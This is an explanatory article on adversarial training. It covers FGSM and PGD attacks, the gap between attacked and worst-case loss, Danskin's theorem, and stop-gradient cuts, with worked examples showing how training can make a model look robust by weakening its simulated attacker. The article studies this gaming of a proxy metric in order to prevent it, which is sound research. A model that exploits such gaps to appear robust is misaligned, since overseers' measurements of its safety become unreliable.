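# Training against a fixed attack: how a model can exploit the attacker's predictable reaction, and what blocking the gradient does about it

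## Training a model against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust to hostile inputs. During training, a second program, the attacker, alters ordinary training inputs so that the current model does badly on them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to do better on the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and most of the theory and controlled experiments still concern them. Developers now train language models in a similar way, with an attacker that searches for harmful prompts instead of altering pixels.

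The simulated attacker uses the model's own parameters to construct its attack, so each training update changes both the model and the attack. The training loss may go down because the model has become harder to fool, or because the attack has become worse at finding inputs that fool it, even though just as many exist.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from a natural one and makes a model give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two panda pictures that a person cannot tell apart, where a network names the animal correctly in one but not the other. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named these inputs and reported that examples built against one network tend to fool others, even networks trained on a different set of images.

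*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to linear behaviour in many dimensions. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and an attacker changes each input by a small amount ε, up or down, whichever moves the sum in the harmful direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum moves by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.03 the sum moves by about 9. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that the common designs behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

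The attacker's budget, ε, is the most that any coordinate of the altered input x′ may differ from the original x. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of pixel brightness. A sensible budget leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so that no classifier can tell what it showed.

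### An inner search and an outer update

Mądry and colleagues also wrote adversarial training in what is now its standard form, as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the input, and L for the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the change within the budget that raises this model's loss the most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each batch of training inputs, it runs the attack on every input using the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters by one small step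 to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at every step for a deep network. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still calls it intractable. Trainers therefore put an approximate algorithm in its place, and two such algorithms matter most. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

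$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss. FGSM uses only this direction and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no attack within that limit could raise it more. The method is crude but works well against undefended models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4% at ε = 0.25.

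The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any coordinate outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from a random point inside the budget. For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. An attack of k steps multiplies the computation in each training step by about k. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* notes that this makes the attack the most computationally demanding part of the procedure.

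This kind of attacker uses the same procedure throughout training, with the same formula, budget and number of steps, but its outputs change because the formula contains θ. Goodfellow and colleagues say they "continually update" their supply of adversarial examples to keep pace with the current model. A fixed list of altered pictures would be much less useful for training, since a network could memorise it. But a fixed procedure is still predictable, unlike a human opponent. Apart from any random starting points, anyone who knows the parameters can compute what the attacker will do after any given update.

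The method produces models that are harder to fool. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of test images correctly without any attack and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust of them for CIFAR-10 at the same budget reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

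### Two ways to lower the same number

The nested formula describes what trainers want. What they minimise is a different quantity, because the attack that stands in for the inner maximum need not find it. Write a(θ, x, y) for the input that the attack procedure produces. The attacked loss is the average of L at that input. The worst-case loss is the average of L at the most harmful input within the budget. Then

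$$\text{attacked loss} = \text{worst-case loss} - \text{gap}, \qquad \text{gap} \ge 0$$

The gap cannot be negative, because the attack's output is one of the inputs within the budget and so cannot do more harm than the worst of them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) set out this decomposition in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* and call the gap the model's "obscurity" to the adversary. The gap depends on both the model and the attack, so a network may have a large gap under FGSM and almost none under PGD.

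An optimiser that minimises the left-hand side has no access to the two terms on the right. A fall in the worst-case loss and an equal rise in the gap lower the attacked loss by the same amount. The attacked loss can therefore fall even as the model becomes less safe, provided the gap grows by more than the worst-case loss does. A perfectly robust model would have an attacked loss of zero, but so would a thoroughly fragile model if the attack missed every one of its weaknesses.

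Here is a toy example of the second route. Suppose the input is a single number, 0, with a budget of 1. The model's loss is 3.0 at −1, its highest value anywhere in the budget, and 0.2 at +1. At 0, the loss curve slopes slightly downward as the input increases, so FGSM follows the slope to −1, where the loss is 3.0. Now suppose the parameters change so that the curve slopes slightly upward at 0 but keeps its values at both ends. FGSM moves to +1 instead, where the loss is 0.2. The attacked loss has dropped by 2.8, which would look like excellent progress on a training chart, but the worst-case loss is still 3.0, so the gap between the two has grown from 0 to 2.8.

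There are models for which it cannot happen. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a classifier that computes one weighted sum w·x + b and reads the label, +1 or −1, from its sign. The worst change moves every coordinate by ε against the correct label, which costs the model ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x + b)\big)\Big)$$

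FGSM finds exactly this value at every setting of the weights. The gap is always zero, and training can lower the attacked loss only by making the model safer. (Safer is not the same as safe: one of their logistic regressions, trained without attacks to tell 3s from 7s, went from 1.6% error to 99% under FGSM.)

Deep networks lack this protection because their loss can curve inside the budget. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks did well against FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes such a model as one that "learns to generate weak perturbations, rather than defend against strong ones."

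The identity treats the worst-case loss as the goal, but people usually care about whether the model gets the answer wrong, and the loss is only a stand-in for that, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) stresses. For example, a ten-class model might give the correct class a probability of 0.3 on one input within the budget and spread the rest evenly, so its answer is right but its loss is about 1.2. On another input within the budget, it might give the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.5, so its answer is wrong but its loss is only about 0.8. An attacker that maximised the loss perfectly would choose the first input and miss the error on the second, so this failure is possible even when the gap is zero.

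### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In adversarial training the goal is a low worst-case loss and the proxy is a low attacked loss. The proxy may be quite informative among networks not trained against the attack. But training searches a vast space of networks for those with low attacked loss, and these include networks whose worst-case loss the attack happens to underestimate.

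Of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, "extremal" fits better here than "adversarial", despite the latter's name. In the extremal variant, selection moves a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The adversarial variant concerns an agent that exploits someone else's metric for its own aims, whereas the simulated attacker makes the metric as accurate as it can.

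Goodhart's law describes a tendency and does not determine how much harm to expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. The identity above has the same form once its signs are flipped so that higher is better, with the gap as the discrepancy. If the goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises, even though the correlation between them falls to zero. The paper calls this case benign. If extreme values are far more likely for the discrepancy than for the goal, and large discrepancies go together with poor outcomes, pushing the proxy up drives the goal to its minimum. The paper's optimiser selects high scorers from a random population, unlike gradient descent, so the theorems do not apply directly to adversarial training. It still seems useful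 to ask of any training attack how easily a model can widen the gap compared with how easily it can become safer.

Uesato and colleagues applied the argument to robustness research and tested it. They note that a held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary error, whereas an attack can err only by making the model look more robust than it is. They suspected that many published defences scored well because they made adversarial examples hard to find, so they attacked several again with better-chosen methods. Where gradients were missing or useless, they used SPSA, which estimates the direction that increases the loss by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points.

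| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% | no lower |

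The denoiser is the most extreme of the four cases. Its designers had tested it on images built to fool the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell from 75% to zero. In all four cases, though, people did most of the optimising, by designing defences, measuring them with an attack and publishing the ones that scored well. The results show that accuracy can differ this much between weak and strong attacks, and that selecting defences with a weak test favours those with such gaps, but not that gradient descent would find those defences on its own.

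The last row is mildly reassuring on that point. The adversarially trained network had trained against PGD, so it could have learned to hide its weaknesses from PGD, yet SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues rightly call this "far from conclusive", since a second attack may miss the same adversarial examples as the first. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the FGSM-trained networks, which collapsed under PGD, and it suggests that the choice of training attack matters a good deal.

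FGSM passes the gradient through the sign function, which returns only −1, 0 or +1. A tiny change in the parameters almost never changes any of those signs, so the derivative of the attack with respect to the parameters is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that gradient descent on FGSM examples does not let the model "anticipate how the adversary will react" to changes in the parameters. With a smoother attack, the training gradient could include that reaction.

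It is unclear whether such anticipation would do harm, because a learner that can predict the attacker's next move might use that to prepare a real defence or to steer the attack somewhere harmless. Blocking the information may not be enough. In the toy case above, the attack was FGSM, so no gradient pointed towards the wider gap, but the gap still opened as soon as the slope at 0 changed sign.

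## The part of the gradient that anticipates the attacker

In adversarial training, a change in the parameters affects the loss by two routes: through the model's output on the attacked input, and through the attacked input itself. Write δ(θ) for the change that the attack makes to x when the parameters are θ, and drop the label y, which stays fixed. The chain rule then splits the gradient of the attacked loss into two parts:

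$$\frac{d}{d\theta}L(\theta, x+\delta(\theta)) \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta)}_{\text{direct term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta)}_{\text{reaction term}}$$

The direct term treats δ as fixed. The reaction term multiplies the rate at which the loss changes with the altered picture by the rate at which the altered picture changes with the parameters (dδ/dθ, with one row per pixel value and one column per parameter). A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a computed quantity as a constant. Applied to δ, it removes the reaction term and leaves the direct term unchanged.

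The sum of the two terms is the exact gradient of the attacked loss. Since the attacked loss is the worst-case loss minus the gap, this gradient equals the gradient of the worst-case loss minus the gradient of the gap, wherever both exist. Descent on the full gradient therefore lowers the worst-case loss and widens the gap in whatever mixture is locally steepest. The direct term alone is generally not the gradient of either the attacked loss or the worst-case loss, and how well it guides training depends on the attack.

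### The reaction term of three one-step attacks

Three simple attacks start from the gradient of the loss at the unaltered input, g = ∇ₓL(θ, x). They differ only in how they turn g into a step.

**The sign step**, δ = ε sign(g), is FGSM, so its reaction term is zero almost everywhere. The exceptions are points where a coordinate of g crosses zero, because the same coordinate of δ then flips between −ε and +ε and the attacked loss can jump. The jump can be large if the loss is curved in the input, as in the earlier toy case with a single input, but it is zero if the loss is linear, because a coordinate with zero slope then has no effect on the loss. The gradient doesn't account for these jumps, but a gradient descent step of ordinary size can cross one.

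The same holds for PGD when it takes sign steps from a starting point that does not depend on θ. Each step adds a fixed +α or −α to every coordinate, and the projection back into the budget does not depend on θ either. So a stop-gradient does not change the computed gradient for the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used. Using one matters for attacks whose steps vary smoothly with the gradient.

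**The unnormalised gradient step**, δ = ηg, moves further where the loss is steeper. Suppose the loss is linear in the input over the length of the step. The attacked loss is then L(θ, x) + η‖g‖², and its gradient splits like this:

$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\|g\|^2, \qquad \text{reaction} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\|g\|^2$$

Both terms push the input gradient g towards zero, and the reaction term doubles the push. For a linear loss, a smaller slope does make the model safer, but training rewards the model out of proportion to the gain in safety. An attacker who can move x by a distance ε in any direction can add ε‖g‖ to the loss, so halving the slope halves that damage. But it cuts the damage from the training attack to a quarter, because that attack also moves half as far.

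The problem is worse with a curved loss. If training flattens the loss at x itself, g goes to zero and the attack stops moving, however high the loss rises a short distance away. A large η helps only while g stays large enough for the projection to cut every coordinate back to ±ε, because the attack is then the sign step and has no reaction term.

**The normalised gradient step**, δ = εg/‖g‖, always travels the full distance ε. Write u for the unit vector g/‖g‖. Changing the parameters can rotate u but cannot shorten the step, and the reaction term becomes

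$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|g\|}\Big(\frac{dg}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(I-uu^\top\big)\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\varepsilon u)$$

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of a vector that lies along u. If the loss is linear in the input, its gradient at the attacked point is still g, which lies entirely along u, so the reaction term vanishes. If the loss curves, the gradient at the attacked point may tilt away from u, which means the attack could have done more damage by moving sideways along the edge of the budget. The reaction term is proportional to the part of this gradient perpendicular to u, so it is nonzero only where curvature has made the attack imperfect. An imperfect attack can still have no reaction term, because it may sit at a poor local maximum where no small sideways move helps. The reaction term also contains the factor ε/‖g‖, which is large when the loss is nearly flat at x, so a small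 change in the parameters can then turn the attack through a large angle.

### Danskin's theorem

The pattern in the normalised step is a case of a general result. If the attack always finds the most harmful input within the budget, the reaction term is zero and the direct term is the whole gradient. When that input lies strictly inside the budget, the loss has zero slope there. When it lies on the edge, the loss still rises outward but has zero slope along the edge, and a small change in θ can only move the maximum along the edge. In both cases, the movement of the attack multiplied by the slope of the loss is zero.

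That argument assumes the worst input moves smoothly as θ changes. A second argument does without the assumption. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss, and let δ* be the most harmful change at one particular setting θ₀. Hold δ* fixed and vary θ. The worst-case loss φ(θ) can never fall below L(θ, x+δ*), and the two are equal at θ₀. Their difference is therefore at its minimum at θ₀, so its gradient there is zero if it exists:

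$$\nabla\varphi(\theta_0) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x+\delta^*)$$

Economists call this the envelope theorem. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) studies image generators that learn by competing with a second network. It proves a version of the theorem for any number of parameters, extending a one-parameter theorem by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal. The proof assumes that both gradients exist.

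John Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, does not take that for granted. It asks that the set of allowed changes be compact (closed and bounded, like the usual budget) and that the parameter gradient of the loss vary continuously with both θ and δ. It then gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes as the parameters move in any direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \,\in\, \delta^*(\theta)} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta)$$

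Here δ*(θ) is the set of all changes that tie for most harmful. If the set contains only one change, φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the direct term at that change.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify taking an ordinary training step on the attacked inputs, though they acknowledged that their networks do not meet its conditions. Common components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the loss. They argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the highest. They responded by considering only a smaller region of the budget in which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to that region. This is correct, but it guarantees progress only against the confined attacker, and the worst-case loss may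 be rising elsewhere in the budget.

Their better defence was an experiment that restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so if much worse inputs existed, gradient-based search was not finding them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) argues similarly that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to an inexact attack, but that the resulting training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation the model trained on.

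The direct term can be wrong when the attack is inexact. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) give a one-parameter example in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. The loss is max(θx′, 0)², the budget lets x′ range from −1 to 1, and θ starts at 1. The worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its derivative in θ is 2. But the slope of the loss in x′ is zero at x′ = 0, so a gradient attack that starts there stays there. The derivative in θ is also zero at that point, so training stops without improving the model. They point out that practitioners generally stop the inner search early instead of running it to a good solution. In the worked example below, an inexact attack produces a harmful direction rather than just a useless one.

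### When several attacks tie

The theorem's formula takes a maximum over every tied attack, while a trainer normally computes the gradient at only one. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that one is enough, because a step against the direct term at any most harmful input lowers the worst-case loss unless that term is zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample. They showed that a step against the gradient at an optimal attack can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

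The original proof takes h to be the gradient at the chosen attack, shows that moving the parameters along +h raises the worst-case loss, and wrongly concludes that moving along −h lowers it. That inference is valid for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a crease where two of them tie, and at a crease the function can rise in both directions. *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, who co-wrote the counterexample, gives the simplest case. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step in the direction −1 raises |θ|.

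In that case θ = 0 was already the best setting, so no step could have helped. With two parameters, training can miss an available improvement. An example is the loss θ₁(1 + 2δ) + θ₂, again with δ between −1 and 1, starting from θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.

- At δ = 1 the direct term is (3, 1), and at δ = −1 it is (−1, 1). Both attacks are optimal, since every δ gives the same loss.
- A trainer who happens to find δ = 1 moves the parameters by −t(3, 1), for some step size t. The loss at δ = 1 drops by 10t, but the loss at δ = −1 rises by 2t, and the worst-case loss is now the latter.
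- Moving by −t(0, 1) instead lowers the loss by t at every δ.

The worst-case loss falls fastest in the direction opposite to the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the tied gradients. Here that vector is (0, 1).

Exact ties are rare for randomly chosen parameters, but training can lead to one. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the crease with a one-parameter model whose loss is log(1 + e^{θx}) at x = 1. With a budget of 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss changes from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ increases through zero. With a budget of 1.2, it changes from −0.1 to 1.1, so the crease is now the minimum and descent leads to it. The paper also proves a general bound in which the gradient of the worst-case loss can differ between two models, however similar, by an amount proportional to ε, because the most harmful input can switch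 abruptly from one place to another.

Real networks seem to have many near-ties for the worst input. Mądry and colleagues found local maxima with similar losses that lay about as far apart as random points in the budget. Cevher also shows PGD runs from different starting points ending at well-separated perturbations with nearly equal losses. The similar losses make it less likely that an attack misses a much worse input, but they also undermine the assumption that the worst input is unique. With near-ties, the direct term is still correct for a small enough step, but a step of practical size may lower the loss at one attack while raising it at another. Fresh random starts presumably reduce this problem, since later batches include the neglected attacks.

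It is less clear how much correcting the theorem helps in practice. Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), based on the proper reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales signals within the network). PGD training still did better on the more usual networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

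Results on text are more discouraging. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), again including Cevher, applied DDi to classifiers of film reviews. Accuracy under one word-substitution attack was 56.5%, compared with 17.8% for the baseline. But DDi also normalises the gradient, and adding only that step to the baseline's training gave 47.2%. The normalisation made the models almost 100% confident in every answer, which left the attacks with hardly any signal to follow. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers rescaled the models' confidence.

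### A worked example

A model with one parameter and one input shows what each term does when the attack is weak. Let θ run from 0 to 1, let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L(\theta,\delta) = (1-\theta)\,\delta + 2\theta\,\delta^2$$

As θ grows, the loss's slope at the unaltered input (δ = 0) shrinks and its curvature grows. For any fixed θ, the loss is convex in δ, so its maximum is at one end of the budget. The loss is 1 + θ at δ = 1 and 3θ − 1 at δ = −1. The first is never smaller, so the worst-case loss is 1 + θ. The best model is therefore θ = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1, and the worst is θ = 1, with a worst-case loss of 2.

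Now train against the unnormalised gradient step with η = 1. The slope at δ = 0 is 1 − θ, so the attack plays δ = 1 − θ, and the attacked loss is

$$(1-\theta)^2 + 2\theta(1-\theta)^2 = (1-\theta)^2(1+2\theta)$$

The direct term is the derivative of the loss in θ with δ held fixed, −δ + 2δ². At δ = 1 − θ, this equals (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ). The reaction term is the slope of the loss in δ times dδ/dθ. At the same δ, the slope (1 − θ) + 4θδ equals (1 − θ)(1 + 4θ), and dδ/dθ is −1, so the reaction term is −(1 − θ)(1 + 4θ). The two terms add up to −6θ(1 − θ).

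| θ | Worst-case loss | Attack δ | Attacked loss | Direct term | Reaction term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.844 | +0.375 | −1.5 | −1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.156 | −0.125 | −1 | −1.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true gradient of the worst-case loss is +1 everywhere, so a good training signal is positive and makes gradient descent lower θ. At θ = 0.25, the direct term is positive, but the reaction term is negative and four times as large. The full gradient is negative at every θ strictly between 0 and 1, so training from any such start moves θ toward 1. At θ = 1, the slope at the unaltered input is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged and the attacked loss is a perfect 0, even though the worst-case loss is 2.

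In the row for θ = 0, the attack is exact, since δ = 1 is the most harmful choice. The direct term is +1, the correct gradient by the envelope theorem, and the reaction term of −1 cancels it. The reaction term would vanish if the attack stayed exact as θ changed, but this attack moves δ below 1, the edge of the budget, as soon as θ rises. Even when an attack is perfect at the current parameters, differentiating through it can spoil a correct gradient.

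Cutting the gradient removes the reaction term and leaves (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ). Below θ = 0.5 this is positive, and training goes to θ = 0, the best model. Above 0.5 it is negative, and training goes to θ = 1, the worst model, even though the learner gets no information about the attacker's reaction. This happens because, when δ is below 0.5, raising θ lowers the loss at that δ but raises it at δ = 1. The higher θ then weakens the next attack, so training keeps raising θ.

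The training loss does not distinguish the good run from the bad one. In a run that starts at θ = 0.25 with a stop-gradient, the attacked loss rises from 0.844 to 1 while the worst-case loss falls from 1.25 to 1. In a run that starts at 0.75, the attacked loss falls smoothly to zero as the model gets worse.

If the attack uses a sign step instead, it sets δ = 1, the most harmful choice, for every θ below 1, because the slope at δ = 0 is positive. The attacked loss then equals the worst-case loss. The direct term is +1 and the reaction term is zero, so training goes to θ = 0 with or without a stop-gradient. (At θ = 1 exactly, the slope is zero and the attack does nothing.) Adding a second unnormalised step to the original attack also helps, but less. The two-step attack reaches the edge of the budget for θ up to about 0.81, so training on the full gradient now reaches θ = 0 when it starts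 below that point, and training with a stop-gradient does so when it starts below about 0.91.

One might conclude that using the whole budget is the protection that counts and that the stop-gradient is a half-measure. With a single input that is nearly true, because the edge of the budget is just two points. With more inputs, an attack can go all the way to the edge and still let training steer it along the edge to a harmless spot. Let the attacker move a distance of up to 1 in a plane, with the loss

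$$L(\theta,\delta) = \delta_1 + \theta\,\delta_2 + \delta_1^2$$

The best model is again θ = 0, because δ = (1, 0) gives a loss of 2 for every θ, and any θ other than 0 allows a higher loss. The normalised gradient step gives δ = (1, θ)/√(1 + θ²), which is always at full distance. At θ = 0.5 the direct term is +0.45 and the reaction term is −0.64, so the full gradient is negative and θ rises. Training settles near θ = 0.77, where the attacked loss is 1.89 and the worst-case loss is 2.10, compared with 2 for both at θ = 0. A stop-gradient leaves only the direct term, θ/√(1 + θ²), which has the same sign as θ, so training returns to θ = 0 from either side.

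Cutting the gradient and using the whole budget are therefore separate protections. In the one-input model with θ above 0.5, the stop-gradient did not protect training, but using the full budget did. In the plane, the attack already used the full budget, and only the stop-gradient kept training from going wrong.

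## Cutting the path from the attack back to the model

Trainers can keep the reaction term out of an update in several ways. Some attacks have a derivative of zero with respect to the parameters, so the term is already zero. When the derivative is nonzero, the program leaves it out of the gradient calculation.

The sign function makes the derivative zero in FGSM and in the usual PGD attack, except where a slope crosses zero. An explicit stop-gradient works on any attack, smooth or not. In a PGD training loop it goes on the perturbation:

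```
for each batch (x, y):
    delta = random point within the budget
    repeat k times:
        g = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to delta
        delta = project(delta + alpha * sign(g))
        delta = stop_gradient(delta)        # the cut
    loss = L(theta, x + delta, y)
    theta = theta - rate * (gradient of loss with respect to theta)
```

The marked line deletes the record of how the program computed δ without changing any numbers in the attack. A single stop-gradient after the inner loop would also remove the reaction term, but placing it inside the loop lets the program free the memory of each attack step before starting the next. The line affects the training gradient only if the attack uses g or g/‖g‖ instead of sign(g).

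Attacks on language models usually search over tokens, the fragments of text that such models read, and keep the candidate that raises the loss most. Like the sign of a number, that choice stays the same under small changes in θ and then switches abruptly when another candidate overtakes it. Some searches use the model's gradients to draw up a shortlist, but they still choose from a list, and no derivative passes through that choice. An attack on continuous values lacks this protection. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) perturbs the vectors of numbers that represent words inside a classifier, which can change smoothly, and it cuts the path explicitly by computing the perturbation with the parameters held constant at their current values.

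A trainer can also use a separate attacker, a second model with its own parameters, and give the learner only samples of the attacker's output. If the attacker's parameters stay fixed and it never uses the learner to produce its output, that output does not depend on θ, so the reaction term is zero and there are no jumps. The dependence returns over a longer stretch of training if the trainer keeps updating the attacker against the current learner.

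### What Goodfellow and colleagues compared

The paper that introduced FGSM also contains an early experiment with differentiable attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues first trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and FGSM inputs. On MNIST, this lowered their network's error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Its error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. With adversarial training, the larger network's error on FGSM inputs was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for an undefended network.

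They also tried two attacks that a learner can differentiate through, which lets training take the attacker's reaction into account. One rotates the input by a small angle towards the gradient, and the other adds a scaled copy of the gradient. They "did not find nearly as powerful of a regularizing result", but gave no figures for this comparison. Their only explanation was that such adversarial examples are perhaps "not as difficult to solve".

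Goodfellow and colleagues chose the sign step because it is strong against a nearly linear loss, and they mentioned the missing derivative as a consequence. The view that the sign function protects training from exploitation came later. If anything, their wording suggests they had hoped that letting the model anticipate the attacker's reaction would help.

The comparison is inconclusive because it changed the attack's strength as well as its differentiability. Suppose the loss is linear, with a slope of 1 in one pixel and 0.1 in each of 99 others. The sign step raises the loss by ε(1 + 9.9) = 10.9ε. A scaled gradient within the same budget can move the first pixel by ε but the others by only 0.1ε each, so it raises the loss by 1.99ε. A network would probably learn less from so weak an attack, even with the gradient through the attack blocked. Goodfellow and colleagues also draw a single conclusion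 about both smooth attacks, though the two differ. A scaled gradient shrinks as the loss flattens, so a model can learn to suppress it, whereas a rotation by a fixed angle always moves the input the same distance.

A regularising effect here means lower error on ordinary test images, so a training method can do poorly on that measure without being any worse for robustness.

In another experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers instead of pixels. Even with the sign function in place, networks whose hidden activations had no upper limit learned to make them very large, so that a change of fixed size had little effect. The direct term alone is enough to drive this growth. Rotating the hidden layers instead prevented this workaround, because the change a rotation makes grows with the activations, but it regularised the networks much less well than perturbing the pixels.

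### The same attack with and without the cut

A cleaner experiment would keep one attack and train twice, once letting the gradient flow through the attack and once blocking it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) did roughly this with image classifiers in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Letting the gradient through made training slower, and they found no other significant difference. However, they call the altered method a variant of FGSM. If it kept FGSM's sign function, the derivative through the attack was zero almost everywhere, so the two runs should have given the same results anyway.

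Their theory gives a reason to expect little difference even for a smooth step, as long as the step has a fixed length and the budget is small. To a first approximation, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs is the same as minimising

$$L(\theta, x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x)\|$$

where the choice of norm depends on how the budget measures distance. The direct term already contains the gradient of this penalty. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained some networks with the explicit penalty and others on attacked inputs, the resulting curves of accuracy and vulnerability matched closely. The cut therefore loses hardly anything while ε is small enough for the loss to look linear, but at larger budgets that argument gives no assurance.

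Virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels, searches for the small change to an input that most alters the model's output probabilities, then trains the model so that this change alters them less. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) reports that the derivative of that change with respect to θ was "quite volatile" and that training with it included did not give effective regularisation. Ignoring the derivative solved the problem. Holding the model's prediction on the unaltered input constant as well further improved results on new data.

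The volatility may come from how the attack's direction is computed. When the input is unchanged, the difference between the two predictions is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the attack has to rely on curvature. The attack uses the direction in which the predictions diverge fastest, which is the leading eigenvector of a matrix of second derivatives. When two directions nearly tie, a tiny change in θ can switch the attack from one to the other.

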